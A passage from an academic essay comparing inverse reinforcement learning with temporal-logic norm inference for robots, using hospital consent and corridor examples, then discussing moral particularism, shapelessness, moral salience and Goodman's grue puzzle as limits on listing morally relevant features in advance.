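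But this kind of general memory grows quickly, reaching over a million possible values with 20 independent yes-or-no signals. It also could not represent a norm against asking again after two refusals, which requires a count. Even "consent status" involves a decision about what to remember. The experiment assumes that the person's wish stays the same while she is silent. On a real ward, an hour-old yes from a patient who has since become confused may no longer be valid, but a designer who stored only the last signal would have unknowingly chosen to treat it as valid.

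The second way is to store the robot's entire history. Kasenberg and colleagues object that the robot would then never be in the same state twice, and the number of states would be unlimited. Even with only six states, there are 6³⁰, or about 2 × 10²³, possible histories of 30 steps. Storing only recent history doesn't help much. To include at least one signal 99% of the time, the robot would have to store the last 21 steps, which can contain 3²¹, or about 10 billion, different sequences of signals. A single yes-or-no memory works without error. However, the objection applies mainly to methods that treat each history as a separate state, because a program that can recognise similarities between histories doesn't need to see the same one twice.

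The third way is to learn the memory together with the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that this is "precisely what norm inference does", because the automaton for an LTL formula stores just the history needed to apply the norm. They concede that other mechanisms could in principle do the same, and suggest recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. However, they doubt that such networks are interpretable enough for ethics. Their concession that other mechanisms could work matters more than their point about norm inference, because researchers have since built several of them.

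### Rewards with a memory

One of them is the reward machine, mentioned in the first section. Its internal states are usually called nodes. At each step, the labels of the new environment state determine the machine's next node and the agent's reward. Parac and colleagues note that the reward is then Markov over pairs of an environment state and a node, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work again. Programs combine the machine with the environment the same way norm inference combines an automaton with an MDP.

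The consent norm needs only two nodes, *allowed* and *not allowed*. From either node, a consent signal leads to *allowed*, a withdrawal leads to *not allowed*, and silence changes nothing. With two nodes and three signals, counting silence, there are only 2⁶ = 64 ways to connect the nodes. This memory is therefore much simpler than the norm's 15-symbol formula would suggest, and a program that searches over memories might find it easily.

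*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a program that learns reward machines from demonstrations alone. It starts with a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its connections and rewards. It keeps changes that make the demonstrations more probable, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. In one of the three test worlds, the demonstrator fetched coffee for an office from one of two coffee machines. Strong coffee earned a reward of 2 and weak coffee a reward of 1. The demonstrator sometimes erred and earned 1.37 on average, while the apprentice that learned from the demonstrations earned 2.0. In the other two worlds, the apprentice did at least as well as the demonstrator.

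Topper and colleagues supplied the propositions, the number of nodes and the possible reward values. They acknowledge that having to know the number of nodes is a limitation. This requirement is close to the foresight that Kasenberg and colleagues doubted designers would have. But a designer who knows that a norm needs two nodes still knows much less than one who knows that it is about consent.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents a method that needs only an upper limit on the number of nodes. If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have left her memory in different nodes. In the corridor example, the nurse turns towards the ward when she comes from the store and towards the store when she comes from the ward, so she must be remembering something.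 The method collects such pairs of histories, finds the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair in different nodes, and uses ordinary IRL to learn the rewards.

This provably yields a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, provided the learner knows how the demonstrator acts after every history up to a certain length. That length is the number of environment states times the square of the maximum number of nodes. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, this comes to 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but in practice six steps were enough.

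Oddly, the method would find no need for a memory in the original consent recordings, because a perfect demonstrator never takes two different actions in any one of the six states after the first signal. Only a slip would reveal the need, because the demonstrator would then correct herself instead of repeating her last action. Shehab and colleagues assume a demonstrator who takes every action with some probability, so slips do occur in their setting.

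The same behaviour can also fit many different machines. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in a certain arrangement without first passing through a forbidden one. Once it had finished, it had nothing left to gain and moved at random, so its later behaviour didn't show whether it had broken the rule. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the data.

The same researchers removed the need for ready-made labels in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026). Their program has to work out both the machine and which grid cells belong together. In Arnold and colleagues' terms, it groups states that are alike for the task and splits those that differ only in their history. It recovered the four rooms and the order of the patrol exactly, apart from the names.

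Even in such a small world, histories of nine steps produced 414 million pairs that the machine had to separate, which took up about 25 gigabytes. A second version queried only the pairs on which the remaining candidates disagreed most, and needed 292,000 pairs and about half the time. Both versions assume that the learner can find out how the demonstrator would act after any history. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation, not yet a practical method.

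### Recurrent networks

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses the other mechanism. It models behaviour with a small number of reward functions and a recurrent network that sets the weight of each one at each step. This would suit the consent case well. One reward could favour care and the other holding back, and the network would only need to switch between them when a signal arrives. Even rewards that depend only on the state would be enough, because the network's memory determines which reward applies.

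The first test of the program used a simulated agent that heads for a goal but may give up when it meets obstacles. Each obstacle raised the probability of giving up by 0.15, to a maximum of 0.9, and the state did not include the number of obstacles met. The program predicted the agent's behaviour better than four earlier methods, and its estimate of the agent's current intention tracked the hidden count.

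The second test used recordings of thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 positions, where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. An earlier method had stored the last two positions as memory, which already makes 127² = 16,129 combinations. On recordings it had not seen, the new program had a log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the earlier method (closer to zero is better). This comparison may overstate the new program's advantage, because its input at each step included the mouse's action at that step, which an apprentice would not have when choosing its own action.

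Sheng and colleagues' results only partly answer the doubt about interpretability. They recovered reward maps that people can recognise as seeking water, going home and exploring. But the rule for switching between these maps, which in the consent case is the norm itself, is spread over the network's weights, about 50,000 parameters in a typical version.

A network that could store the right memory may also fail to learn it. Allchin (*When Does Reward Teach State?*, 2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning, not IRL, to train recurrent networks to steer automata whose current node they couldn't see. Networks of the same type could track the node perfectly on his standard tasks when he trained them on the correct answers. With reward alone, they usually failed on automata in which no event leads from two different nodes to the same one, including in 86 of 103 attempts on new automata of this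 type.

A turn-taking norm has this structure if nothing visible shows whose turn it is, because each turn moves the automaton from whichever node it is in to the other. A consent norm doesn't have this structure, because a yes leads to *allowed* whatever came before. Consent is therefore a relatively favourable case, although Allchin found that networks sometimes fail on automata like this too.

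### Whether the contrast of 2018 still holds

The criticism of standard IRL still holds where the state lacks the relevant history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues repeated it in 2021, writing that traditional IRL requires the relevant memory to be known in advance. The criticism also applies beyond robots on grids. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out that many existing methods for learning rewards assume that the reward depends only on the latest transition.

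But the contrast no longer holds against IRL in general, because Topper and colleagues and Shehab and colleagues use behaviour to infer rewards that depend on the past. Norm inference and IRL overlap to some extent, since Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a form of IRL to infer rules, and one could follow Kasenberg and colleagues in calling this work norm inference. However, a reward machine can express that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee, which a formula that is either true or false cannot. Conversely, a formula such as **GF** p depends entirely on the distant future, to which a discounted reward gives almost no weight. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and proved that reward machines and LTL can each express tasks that the other can't.

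The remaining advantage of norm inference is that people can read, discuss and correct its output. This advantage is clear only over recurrent networks, because a reward machine with two nodes is nearly as easy to read as a formula. There is little evidence on either side about which method learns such norms better in practice. The methods with learned memory work in small worlds and under generous assumptions, and Kasenberg and colleagues never showed that norm inference recovers the consent norm. The consent world, with six states and two nodes, is smaller than the grids that Shehab and colleagues used, but none of these later papers includes it.

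## Whether both methods depend equally on chosen features

Kasenberg and colleagues criticised inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because its state must already contain the relevant history. Norm inference is open to a similar objection, because its propositions must already describe the relevant facts.

### The objection and the reply

The objection has three premises:

1. A learner can infer a norm only if it can write the norm with the propositions it has.
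2. The designers of the system choose these propositions before learning starts.
3. In real surroundings, the designers may fail to supply the propositions that matter morally.

If all three are true, norm inference may miss important norms however much behaviour it observes.

The first premise follows from what a formula is. Designers still normally choose the propositions. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of programs that learn formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), describes propositions as standing for "events or properties of interest", and someone has to decide what is of interest. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) starts from a fixed vocabulary and a known labelling function. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024), the designer also explains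 the demonstrations in ordinary language, but the method assumes that the explanations already mention the salient propositions. The third premise is a prediction about designers, and the ward example makes it plausible, since few people would think of everything that makes a patient's consent valid.

Kasenberg and colleagues call the objection "well-taken" and concede that their assumption about propositions "may not be well-founded in reality". They reply that IRL algorithms also tend to rely on features that someone has supplied. They hope that neural networks, which can already build features for IRL from raw sensor data, will learn to find propositions too, though people might no longer be able to interpret the resulting system.

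Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does depend on chosen features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from people's preferences, still assumes a set of candidate features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) explains that the choice matters so much because describing every possible reward would take infinitely many features, so any finite list leaves some out.

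Methods that use neural networks still depend on chosen features. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses them to learn social norms from demonstrations in small grid worlds. Nobody lists the features of the reward, but the input has one layer for each type of object, showing which cells contain it. In one world, the agent should avoid stepping on vases, which are placed at random. Without the layer for vases, the agent could not have learned where not to step from any number of demonstrations.

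### What the reply establishes

The reply works against someone who prefers IRL, because a fault that both methods share is no reason to choose one over the other, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts both. Kasenberg and colleagues want robots to learn norms that nobody has told them, yet the state in their consent experiment already contained the propositions *consentGiven* and *consentWithdrawn*, put there by someone who knew that consent mattered.

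They argued against IRL that foreseeing which parts of the history matter is virtually equivalent to knowing the norm. If so, foreseeing which propositions matter is too, and norm inference is as unnecessary as IRL.

But the argument is too strong in both cases, because many different norms can be written in one vocabulary. Suppose the only propositions are *touch* and *agreed*. They can be true or false in four combinations, and a norm about single moments can forbid any subset of these, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such norms. They include "never touch", "touch only with agreement" and the perverse "touch only without agreement". With four propositions there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such norms, not counting those about order or time. The learner has to infer from the demonstrations which norm is in force, just as it has to infer the weights in IRL.

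Still, these counts begin after the designer has discarded nearly everything else about the ward, such as the time of day and the colour of the curtains. Once the vocabulary is *touch* and *agreed*, four yes-or-no answers, one for each combination, are enough to identify the norm. It is much less clear how many answers it would take to arrive at *agreed*. So although a vocabulary specifies less than a rule, choosing the vocabulary may be harder than identifying the norm afterwards.

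Norm inference has an advantage over standard IRL because its designers don't have to foresee what to remember about the relevant signals, such as *saysYes* and *saysNo*, though they do have to foresee the signals themselves. For facts about the present, both methods depend equally on the designers' choices.

Scheutz repeated the criticism of IRL in a later paper with Little, *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, which faults it for assuming that a certain set of features is sufficient. Yet their own method for learning general norms also needs propositions, which either come with the environment or have to be learned. They tested the method in a simulated supermarket. The program compares two shopping trips at the locations they have in common. Whenever a proposition has changed between one such location and the next, it infers an obligation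 to bring about that change. It inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave.

The third of these obligations depends entirely on a proposition for having paid. Without it, the same comparison would have produced "get a basket, put food in it and leave", which fits shoplifting as well as shopping.

### Two corridors

Suppose a nurse walks to the pharmacy every night. Corridor A takes 4 steps and corridor B takes 7, but patients sleep in A, so she always takes B. The recordings don't show whether anyone is asleep.

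Suppose the number of steps is the only feature available to IRL. Route B takes 7 steps and route A takes 4, so in the maximum entropy model a weight of w per step makes the odds of B over A e^(7w − 4w), or e^(3w). The nurse always takes B, so w must be positive, which means the robot learns that longer walks are better. Larger values of w always fit better, so a program needs some penalty on large weights. If it stops at w = 1, the odds of B are e³, or about 20 to 1.

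Now let norm inference have a proposition *corridorA*, which is true whenever the walker is in that corridor. It will probably find **G** ¬*corridorA*, "never enter corridor A". Both explanations fit the recordings, and both robots choose correctly until something changes. The table assumes that the robot with the rule otherwise takes the shortest route:

| Where patients are asleep | Nurse | Robot with the reward | Robot with the rule |
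|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | B | B | B |
| Corridor B | A | B, past the sleepers | B, past the sleepers |
| Nowhere | A | B, three steps too many | B, three steps too many |
| The shorter corridor of another wing | the longer one | the longer one | the shorter one, past the sleepers |
| The longer corridor of another wing | the shorter one | the longer one, past the sleepers | the shorter one |

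When the sleepers move to B, both robots make the same mistake. In another wing they make opposite mistakes, and each is right once by luck.

The two robots learned different things because they had different vocabularies. If IRL also has a feature for entering corridor A, it can learn to avoid the corridor by giving that feature a negative weight. If norm inference has only a proposition for reaching the pharmacy, it can at best find that the nurse never arrives in fewer than seven steps, which is the same mistake about longer walks in logical form.

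Suppose the designers now add the missing feature, *passesSleepers*, which is true whenever the walker is in a corridor where patients are asleep. This isn't enough by itself, because patients in the recordings sleep only in A, so passing sleepers and entering A always coincide. The norms **G** ¬*passesSleepers* and **G** ¬*corridorA* are equally long and fit equally well.

IRL has a similar problem. Write w₁ for the weight of a step, w₂ for entering corridor A and w₃ for passing sleepers, where the last two count once per trip. The odds of 20 to 1 require only that

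3w₁ − w₂ − w₃ = 3

The nurse may love walking (weights 1, 0, 0), dislike corridor A (0, −3, 0), or dislike walking but dislike disturbing sleepers even more (−1, 0, −6). A program that selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares would give about 0.82, −0.27 and −0.27. It would still mostly reward long walks, even though the right feature is now on its list.

Only different recordings can resolve this. Suppose that by day, when nobody is asleep, the nurse takes A with odds of 20 to 1. This adds the equation 3w₁ − w₂ = −3, and subtracting it from the first gives w₃ = −6. We still can't tell whether she dislikes walking or likes corridor A, but under either explanation the robot will keep away from sleepers in B and in the other wing. Norm inference gives the same result, because nearly every daytime trip violates **G** ¬*corridorA* and none violates **G** ¬*passesSleepers*.

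The exact form of the new proposition matters too. If the designers had added "patients in corridor A are asleep", both programs could have learned when to avoid corridor A, but nothing about sleeping patients in corridor B.

### Avoiding the choice

Designers can avoid choosing features by giving every state its own feature. Abbeel and Ng point out that a learner can represent any reward function if each state-action pair has its own feature. Kasenberg and colleagues did nearly this in both of their tests, for IRL in the consent world and for norm inference on the grid.

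But a learner with such features can't apply what it learns in one state to any other, so learning about corridor A doesn't help it in a corridor in another wing, however similar the two are. The simpler of Scheutz and Little's two methods has this limitation. It uses no propositions and records which actions norm-abiding shoppers take in each state. If they always take the same one, it treats that action as obligatory. On the way to the shopping baskets, it found an obligatory action for 278 of 349 positions, and a robot that obeyed these obligations learned the task much faster. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the results are "tightly coupled to the observed states" and do not transfer easily to a supermarket with a different layout.

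Even then, somebody has chosen what counts as a state, which in this test was only the shopper's own position. The simulator also monitors a norm against coming too close to other shoppers, which no list of obligations based only on the shopper's own position can express.

### The cost of a longer list

Designers could instead supply a long list of candidates and leave it to the program to find the relevant ones. For norm inference, the main cost is a larger search. Roy and Huang's program starts with every proposition and its negation and combines them with seven operators into larger and larger formulas. To build formulas of one size, it has to store all the smaller ones, including those that don't fit the examples. The table shows how doubling the vocabulary affects several counts. The figures for formulas count a negated proposition as one symbol and ignore the program's limit on nesting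 and its shortcuts for removing duplicates:

| | 4 propositions | 8 propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of propositions that can be true at one step | 16 | 256 |
| Instructions to reach five goals in order | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Formulas with five symbols | about 31,000 | about 188,000 |
| Formulas with seven symbols | about 3.8 million | about 40 million |

The sets in the top row form the alphabet of a norm's automaton. The growth of this alphabet is less serious than it looks, because the automaton's transitions depend only on the propositions in its formula. The growth in the number of formulas is harder to avoid.

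An extra feature barely enlarges the search in IRL, since it adds only one weight, but the learner needs more data. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations is sufficient:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is the acceptable loss compared with the expert, and δ is the acceptable risk of a larger loss. If γ = 0.9, ε = 1 when the highest possible total is 10, and δ = 0.05, ten features require about 12,000 demonstrations and twenty require about 27,000.

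These are worst-case figures, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations in their experiments. They divided a grid of 128 × 128 cells into 64 regions, gave each region a feature, and put rewards in only a few of them. When they specified which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, the program learned from fewer demonstrations.

A longer list of features also allows more wrong explanations, as the three weights did in the corridor example. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against adding a feature every time a robot's behaviour is wrong, because a growing list can lead to spurious correlations. Sometimes the robot already has the right feature but fails to recognise it in new surroundings, and then it needs more varied training for that feature. Norm inference can have the same problem,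 since the two norms about corridors tied only after the designers added a proposition.

If the list is still incomplete, IRL has a guarantee that Kasenberg and Scheutz's method lacks. Abbeel and Ng show that the apprentice's loss is at most proportional to the largest part of any state's reward that the features can't express. So omitting a minor feature can only slightly reduce the apprentice's performance, as later work on teaching risk also found. The guarantee doesn't help on the ward, where the missing feature may be as important as the patient's consent.

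### Who would notice an omission

Readability is a better argument for norm inference than the claim that both methods depend equally on chosen features. If the robot reports that it has learned "never enter corridor A", a nurse can reply that this applies only while patients are asleep there. Anyone reading the list of propositions can also see that none of them concerns sleep.

However, a weighted sum of named features is just as easy to check as a formula. In the corridor example its error is even more obvious, because hardly anyone would believe that the nurse enjoys long walks, whereas "never enter corridor A" sounds like an ordinary hospital rule. Formulas have a clearer advantage over rewards stored in a neural network, like those of Peschl and colleagues, but this advantage shrinks as the formulas grow. Roy and colleagues note that people find formulas hard to interpret if temporal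 operators are nested more than three deep, and a vocabulary that lacks the right word can make a program use long substitutes, such as a list of corridors and hours.

Asking people questions could reveal more. If Roy and Huang's program asked whether it may enter corridor A, a nurse would want to answer that it depends. That answer would point to the missing proposition, but the program accepts only yes or no. It also takes hints in ordinary language. In one example, the hint that a robot should deliver an object after picking it up reduced the number of labelled sequences the program needed from 20 to 16. But the program converts each hint into a requirement on the existing propositions, so it could not represent "people were sleeping there". Their tests could not expose the problem because the simulated teacher's target norms used the same propositions as the program.

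A missing proposition can also show up as a contradiction. Suppose the nurse approves of a daytime trip through A and rejects one at night. If no proposition covers sleep or the time of day, the two trips have the same labels, so no formula can accept one and reject the other. Neider and Roy explain that if no sequence of labels appears in both the good and the bad examples, some formula separates them, although it may be just a long list of differences. So if the nurse's answers are reliable and no formula fits them, the vocabulary must lack something.

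Programs built for unreliable data can hide this signal. Some look for the formula that misclassifies the fewest examples, and would treat either the daytime trip or the night-time one as an error. Fahim and colleagues' method allows for mistakes in the recorded truth values, but only for propositions already on the list. The robot would then treat the nurse's answers as unreliable when the actual problem was that its list lacked a relevant proposition.

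## What makes a feature morally relevant, and whether such features can be listed in advance

In the corridor example, the designers could add a feature for sleeping patients only because they already knew that sleep mattered. Whether designers could do the same for every fact that might affect how a robot should act depends partly on what makes a fact morally relevant.

On a common view, a morally relevant fact is a reason, something that counts for or against an action. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives the example of choosing between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is relevant, but the doctors' average height and eye colour are not. One reason can outweigh another. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child, the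 promise is still a reason to go to dinner, but the child's danger is a stronger reason not to.

People can also agree that something is a reason while disagreeing about why it is one. A utilitarian would say the dying patients are relevant because leaving them would have bad consequences, while a Kantian would appeal to respect for their dignity. So designers don't have to find the correct moral theory before listing relevant features.

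### Four senses of "available"

A relevant fact can be available to a robot in several senses. It may leave a trace that the robot's sensors can pick up. The robot may represent it, meaning that some part of the robot's internal state varies with the fact. The robot may have a term for it, so that its norms or its reward can refer to it. Finally, the robot may treat it as relevant, so that the fact makes a difference to what the robot does. Four examples show how much each of these requires:

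| Fact | Trace | What the robot must represent | Possible term | Sign that it treats the fact as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A yes, a nod or a signature | What the patient agreed to, and whether she still agrees | *consentGiven* | It stops when she changes her mind |
| A lie | The words, and perhaps evidence of what the speaker knew | That the speaker believed something else | *lied* | It corrects the statement |
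| A promise | Words spoken in the past, perhaps out of the robot's hearing | Who promised what to whom | *promised* | It leaves time to keep the promise |
| Age | A face, a voice, a date of birth on the chart | A number of years | *isChild* | It looks for a parent before it goes on |

A robot can represent a fact, have a proposition for it or give it weight without doing all three. A neural network trained to recognise pain in faces may come to represent age, because wrinkles affect how a grimace looks. If the robot has no proposition for age, it still can't learn a norm about children. Designers may also name a proposition *consentGiven* but connect it to a program that detects open eyes. The robot then has the proposition but represents the wrong fact. And a robot can represent consent correctly and have a proposition for it, but still give it a weight of zero, for instance because the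 nurses it watched were in a hurry.

The remedy depends on why the robot misses a morally relevant fact. Adding another microphone helps only if the robot's existing sensors pick up no trace of the fact. If the robot can't represent the fact, more demonstrations won't help.

Age is the easiest of the four to determine, because it can be calculated from a date of birth. Consent and lying depend on what people think, which no sensor records. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Suppose a nurse tells an anxious patient that the doctor will be there soon, but the doctor has gone home. The recording is the same whether the nurse was lying or mistaken. To tell the difference, the robot needs other evidence, such as whether she had read the message saying that the doctor had left.

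The same goes for intentions. Arnold and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a fire hydrant, perhaps to put out a fire or to cool down children in a heat wave. During a drought with emergency limits on water use, the person's intention may matter a great deal.

The robot therefore has to infer such facts, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 70% of patients agree to a wash, that 90% of those who agree nod when asked, and that 30% of those who don't agree also nod, out of politeness or because they misheard. A nod raises the probability of agreement from 70% to only about 88%. A labelling function that labels every nod *consentGiven* would be wrong for about one nodding patient in eight.

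### No moral difference without another difference

The supervenience of the moral on the non-moral, which most philosophers accept, is a general reason to think that the relevant facts exist to be found. It means that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If it is wrong to touch one patient and all right to touch another, there must be some other difference between them. For example, one may have refused, or one may be a child.

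Supervenience implies that a complete non-moral description fixes the moral verdict, but an incomplete description can point to the wrong verdict. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) gives an example. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think it wrong. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and think it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first view.

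Mathematically, supervenience means that the verdict is a function of the full description, but that function could be simple or complicated. Suppose a situation consists of 20 yes-or-no facts. A table that gives the verdict for every combination has 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. If only three of the facts ever matter, eight rows are enough. Supervenience holds whether three of the facts matter or all 20 do, so we can't use it to work out how many matter.

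According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on both sides generally agree that such a table would not be a set of moral principles. Most of each row would be irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the curtains, and the table wouldn't explain why any action was wrong.

The complete description also has to include people's thoughts and past events, which a robot's labels mostly leave out. So two situations with the same labels can differ morally, as the daytime and night-time trips through corridor A did. When they do, supervenience implies that a label is missing. Supervenience is therefore useful for testing an existing list, though it doesn't show which labels a list should contain.

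### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view, in its boldest form, that there are no defensible moral principles. The core of his position, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another and make no difference in a third.

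Dancy starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one that other evidence outweighs.

He thinks reasons for action work the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it can count in favour if the point is to protest against the law. A promise is usually a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if somebody extracted it by threats. Dancy writes that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is hardly a reason to do it.

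If this is right, a reward that gives each feature one fixed weight can't describe morality, because the same feature would sometimes need a positive weight and sometimes a negative one or none. But the reward can be more flexible. Let φ₁ be 1 if the agent keeps a promise and φ₂ be 1 if the promise was made under duress. The term

w · φ₁ · (1 − φ₂)

gives weight to keeping the promise only when there was no duress. Logical norms can express such exceptions too. The price is complexity. Ten yes-or-no features need ten weights if each always counts the same way, and up to 1,023 if every combination of them may have a weight of its own.

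Generalists believe that moral thought depends on principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the debate, several of them have similarly replied that the relevance of a fact can vary with context, as holists claim, but in regular ways that a principle could state. For example, Kant arguably held that making someone happy counts in favour of an action only if the action is otherwise consistent with the moral law.

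Dancy answers that there is no obvious place to stop listing exceptions. A promise is a reason to do what one promised unless the act was immoral, the promise was made under duress, and so on. Even if we listed every exception, he thinks we would not have found a more accurate reason, because the absence of duress doesn't count in favour of keeping a promise. It is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count.

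This distinction matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, since the robot has to detect duress in either case. A list of morally relevant features must therefore include both reasons and whatever can enable, cancel, strengthen or weaken them. Holism suggests that this list is longer than the handful of duties in a code of conduct, though it doesn't prove that the list is endless.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the moral significance of features varies between cases. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes a weak particularism on which some facts change their significance while others always count the same way. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Dancy accepts that there may be some constant reasons, and denies only that morality depends on them. A designer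 could list such features first and be fairly confident whether they count for or against an action. The lack of spoken consent is not one of them, because it hardly counts against treating an unconscious patient after an accident.

Experience is still useful under particularism. Dancy thinks that a good judge learns the different ways a feature can matter, much as a speaker learns the different uses of the word "and". She can reason that a feature might matter now because it mattered before, as long as she then checks whether it does. Particularism is therefore compatible with a list of features to look out for, provided that they aren't given fixed weights.

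### Whether moral concepts have a shape

John McDowell's 1981 argument challenges more directly the idea that morally relevant features can be listed in advance. Cruel acts on a hospital ward might include mocking a patient's stammer, putting the call button just out of reach, and describing a meal in detail to a patient who has to fast. These acts have almost nothing in common as movements and sounds. McDowell argued that however many examples we collect, there "may be no way" of grouping exactly these acts together in non-moral terms, as Väyrynen quotes him in *Shapelessness in Context*. If so, someone who didn't understand cruelty could memorise the examples but not recognise new ones.

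Simon Blackburn called this idea shapelessness. If cruel acts share no pattern that can be described in non-moral terms, no combination of propositions about movements, words and call buttons will pick out all and only the cruel acts, except by listing them. The robot would need *cruel* as a separate proposition, and whoever wrote the labelling function would need to understand cruelty.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that people could not learn such a concept. We have finite minds and see a finite number of examples, yet we can apply "cruel" or "wrong" to acts we have never come across. They say the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern that we have picked up. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises their argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

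The pattern need not be a single common property. Wittgenstein thought games have nothing in common except that they are all games. One game may share a property F₁ with a second, which shares F₂ with a third, which shares F₃ with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four then have the property "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". Tsu grants that this is less trivial than saying each is one of the four games, but points out that nobody has produced a convincing property of this kind for games.

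He also reports an objection by Jay Garfield, who argued that because human minds are limited, a pattern would have to be short and clear for us to learn it. This is doubtful, because a pattern can be learnable without being short. Most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Image classifiers learn to recognise chairs by adjusting millions of parameters, and nobody can summarise the result in a short definition.

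But this also limits how much a designer can use Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. If they are right, a person or a program could learn the pattern from enough examples, but it doesn't follow that anyone could write the pattern down beforehand, or that the description would be short.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a related argument that has the same gap. They hold that a wise person can judge reliably in new situations only if the possible reasons, and the conditions that enable or defeat them, are finite in number. Critics reply that this overstates how reliable wise people are, since their skill may fail when circumstances are new enough. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite list can be too long to write, and people may discover some of its items only when they encounter a case where those items matter.

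McDowell's side has not proved its claim either. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. The strength of the claim is also unclear. It may mean only that the definition of "cruel" contains no non-moral pattern, in which case somebody who surveyed all cruel acts might still find one. Philosophers who use shapelessness to argue against rival theories need the stronger claim that there is no pattern to find. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks concepts like cruelty can't be split into a descriptive part and an evaluative part must accept shapelessness, which in turn commits them to holism and particularism.

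Väyrynen mainly argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is probably not peculiar to morality. The things we call pain or belief may have nothing in common that can be stated without psychological terms. This is somewhat encouraging for people who build robots. If *cruel* is hard to define in terms of sounds and movements for the same reason as *game* or *in pain*, then methods that can learn those two concepts from examples may also work for *cruel*.

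### Learning what to notice

People usually start with some sense of which features are morally relevant, even without a written list. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman proposed in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* that they rely on "rules of moral salience".

Her proposal addresses a problem in Kant's ethics. Kant asks people to test the principle they are about to act on, which he calls a maxim, by considering whether everyone could act on it. But a maxim includes only what the person has noticed. A nurse who doesn't notice that a patient has drawn the curtain for privacy might test the maxim "I will go to the bed to check the drip", which passes easily because it leaves out the intrusion.

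People use Herman's rules to pick out the aspects of a situation that call for moral attention. They learn these rules in childhood, as part of their moral education. The rules alone don't determine what anyone must do, so in the terms used for robots they supply a vocabulary but not a norm. They can also be mistaken. People brought up to disregard the wishes of servants or patients may apply every principle they know and still fail to consider the servant or patient they are dealing with. Herman thinks the moral law, which requires respect for persons, gives people grounds for correcting such rules.

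Tsu defends the particularist view that rules play no essential role in perceiving moral properties, so it is disputed whether people who learn to perceive them are learning a set of rules. Either way, they learn largely from other people, who point things out, correct mistakes and explain them. A robot that only watches nurses gets no such guidance.

### Why behaviour cannot choose the vocabulary

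A puzzle from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows why recordings alone, however many, can't make up for the missing upbringing.

Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain time t and green, or not examined before t and blue. If t is still in the future, all the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

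A similar problem arises on the ward. We can call a patient *yesish* if he says yes before next New Year's Day, or says no from that day on. In this year's recordings, the nurses touch only patients who say yes, and these patients are all *yesish*. Each recording is therefore equally probable under the norms "touch only patients who say yes" and "touch only *yesish* patients". Even a million such recordings would leave the odds between the two norms unchanged, but from New Year's Day the second norm would permit touching only patients who say no.

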